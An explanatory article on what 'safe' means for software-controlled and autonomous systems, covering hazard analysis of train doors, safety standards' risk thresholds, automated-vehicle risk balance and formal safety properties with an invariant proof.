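# What "safe" means for software and autonomous systems, and why safety cannot be guaranteed absolutely

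## How can a computer system cause harm?

In engineering, safety concerns the harm a system can do to people, property or the natural environment. Until about 1980, engineers seldom let software control dangerous machinery directly. Computers did the calculations, and people or simpler devices gave the commands. Software now controls car brakes, chemical plant valves and the flight surfaces of airliners, and some vehicles travel with nobody on board who could take over. Engineers and computer scientists disagree about what makes such a system safe. Some mean that its risk is acceptable, while a theorist of programs may mean only that the program never enters a forbidden state. A more basic question is how a computation, which only changes stored symbols, can lead to an injury.

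### The control loop

Explanations of how a computer system can cause harm usually start with a control loop. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) works through the example of a passenger train's automatic door controller in detail. Sensors measure the position of the doors and detect anything in the doorway. The controller, a computer, receives these readings along with signals about the train's motion, its position at the platform and any emergency. It sends a command to an actuator, the door motor, which moves the door. The sensors then measure the new position and the cycle repeats. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the same example, lists four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing.

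A controller uses its readings to update a process model, its stored description of the thing it controls, and chooses commands based on that model. In software the model is a few variables, while in a human operator engineers call it a mental model. In the slides, the variable for the train's motion has three possible values: stopped, moving and unknown. The program needs "unknown" for when a sensor fails, because otherwise it would have to treat the train as either stopped or moving, which may be wrong.

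In many systems, a person and a computer share control, and an accident can involve both. When one train ran into the back of another in Spain in October 2026, killing at least 68 people, authorities that day blamed both a computer system failure and apparent human error (Kent, 2026, *What caused the deadly train crash in Spain?*).

### Why software alone cannot injure anyone

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on computer-controlled systems since around 1980, concludes from the loop that a program by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, despite the everyday phrase "unsafe software". A program is an abstraction that outputs only bits. It cannot catch fire or explode, and a physical injury usually takes physical energy, such as that of a closing door or a fall onto the track. That energy comes from the machinery the program controls, so an engineer who has only the program's text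 cannot tell whether it is dangerous.

The builders of the European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software that had worked without trouble on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and on its first flight, in 1996, the software led to an explosion and the loss of the cargo.

Software can cause harm through a person who acts on its output. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) mentions a language model that gives incorrect medical advice to a user who relies on it. No machinery is involved, but the patient who takes the wrong dose plays the role of the actuator, so the example is consistent with Leveson's claim. Under that claim, programmers still bear considerable responsibility, because their code determines which commands or advice the system gives. But no one can judge the program without asking what, or who, will act on its output.

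### Hazards and the wrong command

In most of this field, harm means injury, death, or damage to property or the environment, though some standards count only injury to people. A hazard is a state or condition of the system that can lead to harm under certain circumstances. Thomas lists three hazards for the train: the doors may close on someone in the doorway, they may open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or passengers may be unable to get out in an emergency.

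Whether harm follows depends on the environment, which is everything outside the system's boundary that interacts with it, such as the passengers, the platform and the weather. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method developed at MIT, advise analysts to draw the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. In their example, the engineers of a nuclear power plant control neither the wind nor the location of the nearest city, so the hazard they try to prevent is the release of radioactive material. Similarly, a train's designers cannot stop a passenger from leaning on a door, but they can try to keep the door shut.

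A condition can also be a hazard even if its cause is unknown. In September 2026 a door came open on a German high-speed train at 200 km/h. Abendzeitung's *Nothalt im Tunnel* (2026) reports that the operator, Deutsche Bahn, could not at first explain why, although it said the train was not at fault.

Whether a door command is dangerous depends on the state of the train. Thomas therefore describes a hazardous command by specifying the controller, the command, whether the controller sends or withholds it, and the context. The contexts for the command "open" are as follows.

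| Train | Emergency? | Position | If the controller sends "open" | If it withholds "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes or no | Anywhere | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Anywhere | Not hazardous, unless late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Away from a platform | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Not hazardous | Hazardous only if someone is in the doorway |

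For a moving train the entries hold even in an emergency, on Thomas's assumption that passengers can walk through to another car.

A wrong process model often leads to a harmful command because the right command depends on the state of the train, and the controller has access to that state only through its model. If the variable for motion reads "stopped" while the train is in a tunnel at full speed, a program with no mistake in its logic will send the command that suits a train at rest. Leveson regards this kind of mismatch as the most common source of unsafe commands from both people and computers, a judgement based on long experience with accident reports rather than a count.

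A computer's model of the system it controls can be wrong for several reasons. Thomas examines a case in which doors close on a passenger because the model shows a clear doorway. The sensor may have failed, or its reading may have arrived late or corrupted. The designers may also have left the signal out, in which case nothing has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander that crashes for a similar reason. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration produces a touchdown signal in mid-air, and the computer switches off the thrusters, which would have been correct on the ground.

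### An open door in London

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019) describes a London Underground train that travelled with its doors open, which the door controller is supposed to prevent. On 1 September 2018, the train stopped at Finchley Road, where some of its doors opened without a command from the operator and others stayed shut. His buttons would not open or close any of them. The investigators thought faults elsewhere on the train had probably overloaded the control system.

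A circuit called the door interlock normally stops a train from leaving with its doors open, because the circuit is complete only when every door is fully closed. While dealing with the doors, the operator turned a switch that bypassed the interlock. He then started the train without noticing that some doors were still open, and on this type of train no alarm sounds when the interlock is bypassed. The train took 56 seconds to reach the next station, travelling at up to 62 km/h with ten doorways open and about 30 passengers on board. Nobody fell out or was injured.

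So the hazard was real and the harm was nil. A crowded train with the same ten doorways open would have been a worse prospect, and the concept that captures the difference is risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* splits the probability into two parts, the chance that the hazard arises and the chance that an accident of a given severity then follows:

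P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(harm, given the hazard)

Suppose that a train's doors open in motion on one journey in a million, and that a passenger falls out on one in a hundred of those journeys. A passenger then falls on one journey in 100 million. Crowding makes a fall more likely when the doors open, even if they open no more often, so the risk can grow without any change to the software.

### From fault to failure

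Part of what went wrong at Finchley Road was an equipment breakdown, and engineers have a separate vocabulary for breakdowns. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish three words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering the service it should. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of the error.

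Suppose a programmer has written the train's door controller to treat a missing speed reading as zero. This is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as readings keep arriving. It becomes active when electrical noise wipes out a reading while the train is travelling at 60 km/h, and the stored value for the train's motion changes to "stopped". That false value is an error, and it isn't visible from outside the system. If the next good reading arrives before anyone asks for the doors to open, it overwrites the false value and the error has no effect. If a request comes first, the controller fails by sending the "open" command.

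The train may still be safe. In this scheme, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, and the chain starts again at that level. A separate relay that cuts power to the door motors when the train is moving faster than walking pace would stop the chain before the train itself failed. Avižienis and colleagues call this protective redundancy, and they observe that systems often contain unintended redundancy that can stop an error in the same way. They add that most of the faults that remain in large programs are very hard to reproduce, because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

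Reliability and availability are two common measures of quality based on failure. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time in stated conditions. Availability is the system's readiness to deliver correct service when someone needs it. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A door controller that freezes for one second every hour is available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, yet it has almost no chance of running for a whole day without failure. A controller that breaks down once a year and stays broken for three days is available only about 99.2 per cent of the time, but on most days it will not fail.

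Neither number is a good guide to harm. In the door controller's simplest failure, the doors do not open at a station, and passengers are annoyed because they miss their stop. Thomas marks this case "not hazardous" because it leads to none of his three hazards. He notes that the answer would change if the analysts had counted inconvenience among the losses to prevent. It would also change if the train were on fire. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by their consequences, from minor ones, whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of the service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater. Doors that fail to open at a station when there is no emergency belong near the minor end.

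A system can also cause harm without any failure. *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a car going too fast for the weather, though every part of it may be working perfectly. Similarly, the train's specification (the statement of what the system must and must not do) might require the doors to close twenty seconds after they open, without mentioning people in the doorway. A controller that followed this specification could injure a slow passenger.

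Some engineers would call this a failure because they define the word differently. Thomas counts a component as failed only if it departs from its specification, and this one did not. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so they would say that the service failed and that the fault was in the specification. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one. Engineers who speak of accidents without failure use the narrower definition, and mean that each component did what its specification required.

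### Accident and attack

Nobody in these cases wanted a passenger to get hurt. In the usual engineering sense, safety concerns accidental harm and security concerns deliberate attack. Lin and colleagues explain the difference with a message sent between two parties, and the same explanation applies to the signal that tells the door controller the train has stopped. A passenger can fall out whether that signal is corrupted by accident or forged, but the two problems need different defenses. If noise garbles the signal, a checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal the error. An attacker who forges the signal can compute a matching checksum, so designers need an authentication code that depends on a secret key. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an article on Chinese technical vocabulary, follows the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in describing the difference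 as one of direction: safety is about what the system does to its environment, and security is about what the environment does to the system. The two overlap when, for instance, a cyberattack makes a train's brakes fail.

Chinese uses the single word *anquan* for both safety and security. Zhao argues that this blurs risk reviews and standards, and proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, already a common word for protective security, for security. English has two words, but its speakers don't always distinguish them. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem.

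## Does "safe" mean no risk or acceptable risk?

Suppose again that a train's doors let a passenger fall on one journey in 100 million. Some engineers would call that train safe and others would not, even if they agreed on every fact about the doors, because they define "safe" differently. A system is safe under an absolute definition only if it does no harm, and under a threshold definition if its risk of harm stays below a level that somebody has judged acceptable.

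### The definitions side by side

Leveson's 1995 textbook *Safeware* defines safety in absolute terms, as freedom from accidents or losses. The US Department of Defense's 2012 standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E) is stricter, defining it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness or damage. The London Underground train that ran with its doors open was safe on that journey by Leveson's definition, but not by the military's.

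Threshold definitions come mostly from the bodies that write civilian standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint guide for standards committees, *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". An ISO/IEC vocabulary published in 1986 had already defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

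Standards for particular industries adapt this wording. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, and grades their functions by safety integrity level, a measure of how dependable each must be. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers dangerous vehicle behavior that occurs without a malfunction, and UL 4600 covers self-driving vehicles. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) traces the definition from Guide 51 through IEC 61508 to the car standards, and finds the same intent under different words. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the three vehicle standards in detail.

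| Text and current edition | Meaning of "safe" or "safety" | What counts as harm | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson, *Safeware*, 1995 | Freedom from accidents or losses | Losses at or above a level that the analysts specify | No threshold for risk |
| MIL-STD-882E, 2012, with Change 1 of 2023 | Freedom from conditions that can cause harm | Death, injury, occupational illness; damage to equipment, property or the environment | Nobody, in the definition; in practice an official accepts the remaining risk |
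| ISO/IEC Guide 51, third edition, 2014 | "Freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Injury or damage to health; damage to property or the environment | "The current values of society" |
| IEC 61508, second edition, 2010 | "Freedom from unacceptable risk" | As in Guide 51 | As in Guide 51 |
| ISO 26262, second edition, 2018 | "Absence of unreasonable risk" | Physical injury to people only | "Valid societal moral concepts" |
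| ISO 21448, 2022 | The same, for hazards that come from gaps in the specification or limits of the technology | As in ISO 26262 | As in ISO 26262 |
| UL 4600, third edition, 2023 | Having an acceptable risk, after protective measures, for the whole system | Injury or death of people or animals; damage to property or the environment | The authors of the safety case |

Two of these editions may soon be replaced. ISO/IEC began a periodical review of Guide 51 in October 2024. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for a third edition of IEC 61508, and IEC registered the final text of its definitions for approval in June 2026. An earlier draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists new terms for artificial intelligence among the main changes. The US military standard has already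 changed once, and its current text is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) lists the additions, most of which concern harm to civilians. The definition of safety is not among them.

Safety standards define harm differently. If a driverless car wrecks an empty parked car, the damage counts as harm under UL 4600 but not under ISO 26262.

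It is harder to say who sets the threshold. No society publishes a figure for the risk it tolerates, so somebody has to turn its values into one. Guide 51 leaves the assessment either to the committee that drafts a standard or to the manufacturer that applies it. Braun and colleagues describe a "translation gap" between a society's moral concepts and the criteria engineers can use. They add that a system may meet an official criterion and still not win public acceptance. UL 4600 gives developers the most latitude. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and Koopman and Widen point out that they also decide in it what "safe" will mean.

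The standards also differ in whether their thresholds apply to each hazard or to the whole vehicle. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers who follow ISO 26262 usually examine hazards one at a time and consider the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to add the risks together. Suppose the limit for each hazard is one driver killed per million every year, and a car has 200 separate hazards at that limit. Each hazard is acceptable on its own, but together they kill about one driver in 5,000 every year. UL 4600 sets its threshold for the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding the risks together.

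### Why standards bodies gave up on zero

Guide 51 says the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and calls this a misunderstanding. It argues that every product contains some hazard, so there is always some residual risk (the risk that remains after protective measures). For example, a kitchen knife sharp enough to cut bread can also cut a finger. The guide also warns that a measure against one risk can create another. A train door that reopened at the slightest contact might never close on a crowded platform, and could hold the train beside a fire.

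ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises standards committees to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives wherever possible, because buyers may read them as a promise of no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

They describe "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, but their formal definition of safety does not mention recognition, so the two are not entirely consistent. A battery with an undiscovered defect that will start a fire in one house in ten would be safe under the description, because nobody has recognised the hazard, but unsafe under the definition, because no society would tolerate the risk.

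In 1958 the US Congress adopted a zero-risk rule for cancer-causing substances in food. The rule, known as the Delaney Clause, bars regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however little of it people would eat. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the rule came to cover quantities that no laboratory could have found in 1958. The Food and Drug Administration later approved a dye called Orange No. 17 after estimating its lifetime cancer risk at one in 19 billion at worst. In 1987 a federal appeals court overturned the approval because Congress had made no exception for trivial risks in a matching clause for colourings.

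A zero limit on one risk can also increase the total risk. In the same year, the National Research Council warned that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and instead required "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result. The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration relied on it to withdraw permission for Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism responsible does not occur in humans.

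A limit of zero was achievable for a dye because a manufacturer can leave it out, but engineers can seldom remove the energy that makes a machine dangerous, because the machine needs that energy to do its job, as a train does to move.

The US Supreme Court had meanwhile rejected a zero-risk reading of "safe" in another law. Its 1980 decision concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that nobody had shown any exposure to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly reach. The Court ruled against the agency. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that the agency had to find a significant risk to workers before lowering the limit, because "safe" in the statute "is not the equivalent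 of 'risk-free'". He observed that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk.

As a guide, Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and he left the agency to decide where in that range a risk becomes significant.

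Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that workers would go unprotected whenever the science was too uncertain to quantify the risk. Later events gave his objection some support. The agency did not reissue its limit of 1 part per million until 1987, nine years after first issuing it, this time with an estimate of the deaths it would prevent.

### Leveson's reason for keeping an absolute goal

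Leveson accepts that no useful machine is free of all risk, but she keeps the absolute definition as an ideal because a risk threshold can affect design. A team that defines safety as acceptable risk can meet its target on paper by estimating that a dangerous event will be rare. For software or a new design, there may be little evidence for that estimate. Aiming for no accidents gives the team more reason to look for ways to remove the hazard, such as fitting train doors with a motor too weak to crush anyone. Leveson also objects that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the ones who bear it.

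The US military standard defines safety absolutely, as freedom from dangerous conditions, but states that zero risk is usually unattainable. It defines *system safety*, the engineering discipline, as the pursuit of acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. *System Safety*, an entry by Fairley, Pyster and Squires in a reference work on systems engineering, likewise distinguishes safety in general, defined as freedom from harm, from a discipline that minimises hazards.

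The military standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible official is willing to accept without further measures. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone still ranks as a medium risk even if its probability is below about one in a million, and an official has to accept that risk before people may be exposed to it. For the two highest grades of risk, a representative of the users must also agree. Engineers may record a hazard as "eliminated" only when it is no longer present, and no amount of training, warning signs or protective clothing is enough to justify that grade. The process requires an official to accept a stated risk and the program to record the decision, but it doesn't require anyone to declare a weapon safe.

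The two kinds of definition lead to similar methods. Guide 51, like Leveson, puts removing hazards by design ahead of guards and warnings. They differ in when to stop. Guide 51's procedure is to reduce a risk until it becomes tolerable, so a team could leave in place a tolerable hazard that it could easily have removed, which someone with Leveson's goal would still consider a defect.

Leveson's definition also requires judgements of acceptability. *Safeware* defines an accident as an event that causes at least a specified level of loss, and somebody has to choose that level. Thomas made a similar judgement when he left passengers' inconvenience out of the losses for the train doors.

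### Ways to choose a threshold

British law closes the gap in Guide 51's procedure by requiring employers to keep reducing a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

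For example, suppose adding the missing interlock alarm to the Jubilee line trains would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths over the life of the fleet. If the operating company values preventing one death at £2 million, the alarm is worth £200,000. If the alarm costs £300,000, the company should fit it, because 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it costs £10 million, or 50 times the benefit, the company could reasonably decline. No official formula sets the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

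In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances. It considers a yearly risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers have to show that they have done what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

Regulators in the United States and the European Union mostly use the absence of unreasonable risk as their test instead. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this is closer to the British test than it appears. American regulators consider how useful a product is, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether a better design was available. In practice, both tests usually turn on whether the maker could have reduced a particular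 risk further, and seldom on the product's overall rate of harm.

Both tests become stricter as technology improves. Guide 51 likewise advises committees to review the tolerable level of risk when improvements become affordable. A new car without automatic emergency braking might have passed in 1990, while an identical new car might fail today.

Another approach is to require that a new system be no worse than the one it replaces. French railway engineers call this *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Its advantage is that designers can set a numerical target from past accidents. If comparable lines have two deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, the new line must not exceed that rate, and its designers can divide that allowance among the doors, brakes and signals. Braun and colleagues describe the same procedure for other novel systems. However, the method requires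 a comparable system, and it gives a designer who has matched the old record no reason to make a cheap improvement.

For driverless cars, the existing system is the human driver. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry proposed that no authority should license automated driving unless it was expected to do less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If a car met that condition, the remaining unavoidable risks could be acceptable. According to Koopman and Widen, positive risk balance has since become the German car industry's main guide to acceptable safety.

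The rule does not specify how much less harm is enough. Koopman and Widen cite work by Liu and colleagues on public attitudes, which suggests that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggested a much lower threshold. They modelled many possible futures and found that allowing automated cars on the road when they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver nearly always saved more lives than waiting for near-perfect ones.

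A margin of 10 per cent is small compared with the differences among human drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new automated car that drives in fair weather on empty city streets with the average human driver, who has a twelve-year-old car, drives on snow and at twilight, and is sometimes drunk. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A car that stayed on the safest roads could therefore look several times safer than the average driver even if it drove no better.

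Safety equipment can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the existing fleet causes 100 deaths over some distance, and a new car with automatic emergency braking would cause 80 over the same distance with a person driving and 90 with the computer driving. The automated car is 10 per cent safer than the fleet, but letting the computer drive adds ten deaths. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the lives saved by the braking system offset the deaths added by the computer. They cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment.

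### When total deaths halve and pedestrian deaths double

Even a fair comparison of total deaths can hide a change in who dies. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical automated fleet that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The example below uses invented numbers for a country with 1,000 road deaths a year.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
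| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 | Doubled |
| Everyone else on the road | 800 | 100 | Down by seven-eighths |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | Halved |

An automated fleet can halve total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths only if pedestrians account for at most a quarter of the original deaths. If their original share is *p*, doubling it gives 2*p* of the original total. This cannot exceed the half that remains, so *p* can be at most 0.25. In the United States, pedestrians account for a little under a fifth of road deaths.

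Whether a particular person gains depends on how they travel. Suppose that a fraction *w* of someone's risk of dying on the road comes from walking. In the new system their risk, as a multiple of the old one, is

2*w* + (1 − *w*)/8

This is less than 1 when *w* is below about 0.47. Risk halves for someone with the average mix, where *w* is 0.2, but doubles for someone who only walks and gets none of the benefit of riding in the cars.

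Whether this fleet counts as safe depends on the criterion. It easily meets the requirement of a positive risk balance. It fails the recommendation in a 2020 European Commission report that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if overall harm falls. Under ALARP, the answer depends on how much it would cost to make the cars better at avoiding pedestrians. American regulators would probably look for a defect behind the pattern of pedestrian deaths, and might require a recall regardless of the total number of deaths. ISO 26262's appeal to societal moral concepts does not settle the matter, because people disagree about such cases.

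Koopman and Widen argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient, partly because harm should not shift to people who are already vulnerable, such as pedestrians, children or road workers, and partly because a good average does not excuse negligence. In one hypothetical case, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining death occurs because a car rolled through a stop sign. A court would judge a human driver on the crash in question, even if that driver had saved a thousand lives. Regulators have treated software similarly. Tesla had to recall cars that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and a good overall crash record would not have been enough to avoid the recall. Koopman and Widen also object that fatal crashes are too rare for anyone to measure the balance when a fleet is new.

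There is also a serious case for accepting the fleet in the example. Rejecting it would spare 200 pedestrians a year, but 700 other people would die, and their families would grieve as much. Kalra and Groves's argument against waiting applies here too, because each year of delay would mean 500 more deaths on balance. There is also no particular reason to consider the present distribution of deaths fair, since nobody chose it. And a rule that no group may be worse off gets harder to satisfy as the number of groups grows. Koopman and Widen's examples of vulnerable groups include cyclists, elderly people, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. With enough such groups, deaths in one of them will probably increase by chance alone, and a strict rule would then block almost any change to the roads.

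The case for a separate limit on pedestrian deaths depends largely on whether the maker can fix the problem with pedestrians. Suppose six months' work would bring pedestrian deaths back down to 200 a year without changing the other figures, for a total of 300. Delaying release for those six months would lead to about 250 additional deaths. The repair would then save 200 lives a year, making up for the delay in fifteen months, provided that the maker would not otherwise have done the work. Releasing the fleet at once and repairing it six months later would save more lives than either delaying release or never making the repair. But a company that has already passed the only test has little reason to hurry, and that is the best argument for a separate limit. If no repair were possible, the limit would only lead to more deaths, and the case for judging by the total would be much stronger.

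### Systems that are meant to do harm

All these criteria assume that less harm is better, which is not straightforwardly true of a weapon. Braun and colleagues, engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, consider a ground-based air defence system, which fires missiles at airborne targets and may stand in the middle of a city. They observe that military standards define safety in absolute terms but then manage tolerable risk, as other standards do. Civilian definitions, read strictly, count the destruction of an attacking aircraft as harm, so an engineer who minimised harm would build a weapon that did not work.

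They therefore sort the risk into three categories. The first is unintended harm, which includes falling debris, a missile that misses its target and hits the ground, and a launch that nobody ordered. Engineers should reduce this as they would in any civilian system. The second is intended harm to the attacker, which is a matter for military decisions and the law of armed conflict. The third is the harm the attacker will do if nobody stops it, which must be counted to compare deploying the system with not deploying it. Without an external threat, there would be little justification for accepting the other risks.

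Suppose an incoming missile would kill 20 people in a government building. An interceptor that works nine times in ten would reduce that to 2 deaths on average, but its debris would kill 1 person in the streets nearby. Expected deaths fall from 20 to 3, which favours deployment. Braun and colleagues argue that this is not a risk subsidy, because the benefit and the damage belong to the same scenario. But they may still fall on different people. The person killed by the debris may never have been in danger from the missile, and is in much the same position as the pedestrian in the automated fleet.

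The threat is also the part of the balance that engineers know least about. Braun and colleagues concede that assessing it requires assumptions about what an adversary will do, and that the defence system can affect those assumptions by deterring an attack, becoming a target or encouraging an arms race. Their conceptual proposal gives no figures for any of this. They also suspect that a society at peace would hardly tolerate an accidental launch that endangered civilians, and that the balance might shift dramatically under threat of attack. A defence system can take decades to develop, so its designers may have to choose an acceptable level of risk without knowing whether the people living around it will be at peace or at war.

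## What does it mean to say that a program never does anything bad?

Theorists of programs call a program safe if it can never produce a specified bad event, such as a train's doors opening while the train is moving. The program either can produce the event or can't, so they don't need to estimate how likely each kind of harm is, as the designers of an air defence system must before they can call it safe.

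This sense goes back to Leslie Lamport's 1977 paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Lamport was studying programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all, so he wanted proofs instead. He divided the things to prove into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For a program that computes an answer and stops, never stopping with a wrong answer is a safety property, and eventually stopping is a liveness property. In a later note on the paper, Lamport says he took both names from Petri nets, a mathematical way of modelling concurrent systems, rather than from the engineering of dangerous machinery.

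### Executions and properties

A state gives a value to every variable, such as whether the train is moving and whether its doors are open. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …, in which the program moves from each state to the next in a single step. If a program stops, theorists repeat its final state forever so they can treat all executions alike.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of sequences of states. For example, the property "the doors are never open while the train is moving" is the set of all sequences that contain no state with a moving train and open doors. A program has the property if every sequence of states it can produce is in the set.

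A program that never does anything bad must avoid it on every run, which is a strict requirement. In his textbook *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) says he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99 per cent of the times he ran it. He asks for more because that percentage can change. A small change to the hardware, or to another program on the same computer, can make common an order of events that had never occurred before, and a program that ran correctly for years may then start to fail often.

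### The point of no repair

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, then at Cornell University, gave the definition of a safety property that theorists still use. A property P is a safety property if

∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σ and β stand for any infinite sequences of states, and σᵢβ is the first i states of σ followed by β. In words, if an execution violates the property, there is a point after which nothing can repair the violation.

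Suppose the doors open at 60 km/h and close again two seconds later. The train is back in a harmless state, and perhaps nobody fell out. But the execution now contains a state with a moving train and open doors, and no later state can remove it. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, adds that there is always a shortest opening stretch that violates the property, so an engineer can point to its last step and say that the violation happened there. (If the stretch is only one state long, the program was wrong from the start.)

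A finite record is therefore enough to prove that a program violated a safety property, which matters for monitoring programs as they run. Schneider later argued that the security policies a system can enforce correspond to safety properties.

The definition covers more than physical danger. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at the same time. Two programs that violate it by printing on the same printer at once can mix up their pages. Another example is first-come-first-served, where the bad event is serving a later request before an earlier one.

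### A proof about train doors

To prove that something never happens, theorists look for an invariant, a statement true in every state of every execution. For the train, the invariant is that the train is at rest or its doors are closed.

A simple model of the train has three variables: whether the train is moving, whether the doors are open, and whether the brakes are on. The train starts at rest with the doors closed and the brakes on. The controller and the train can then take five kinds of step, in any order that the conditions allow.

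| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open the doors | Brakes are on | Doors are open |
| Close the doors | None | Doors are closed |
| Release the brakes | Doors are closed | Brakes are off |
| Depart | Brakes are off | Train is moving |
| Stop | None | Brakes are on and train is at rest |

The proof is by induction. It shows that the invariant is true in the initial state, and that if it is true before a step, it is still true afterwards.

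A direct attempt fails. Consider a train at rest with its doors open and its brakes off. The invariant is true in this state, but the train may depart, and then the invariant is false. The controller can never reach this state, because it releases the brakes only when the doors are closed, but the invariant doesn't contain that information. The proof needs a stronger statement, with two parts:

- A: if the brakes are off, the doors are closed.
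- B: if the train is moving, the brakes are off.

Together, A and B imply that a moving train has closed doors. Both are true at the start, when the brakes are on and the train is at rest. The remaining work is to check each kind of step, assuming that A and B were true before it:

- Opening the doors requires the brakes to be on, so by B the train is at rest. Afterwards the brakes are still on and the train is still at rest, so A and B are true.
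- Closing the doors cannot make A false, and has no effect on B.
- Releasing the brakes requires closed doors, so A is true afterwards. B is true because the brakes are off.
- Departing requires the brakes to be off, which is all that B asks, and has no effect on A.
- Stopping puts the brakes on and brings the train to rest, so neither A nor B has anything left to forbid.

So five short checks cover infinitely many executions, of any length. Lamport calls a statement like "A and B" an inductive invariant. He says that the only way to prove an invariant is to find an inductive invariant that implies it, and that learning to write these requires practice.

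In his 1977 paper, Lamport applied the method to two processes that share a buffer that holds up to *b* messages. One process puts messages in and the other takes them out, and he proved that the number in the buffer always stays between 0 and *b*. He attached a statement to each point in each process and checked that the process's own steps kept its statements true. Because the two processes run at once, he also had to check that no step of one could make a statement attached to the other false. Engineers would need the same check if one computer controlled the train's doors and another its brakes.

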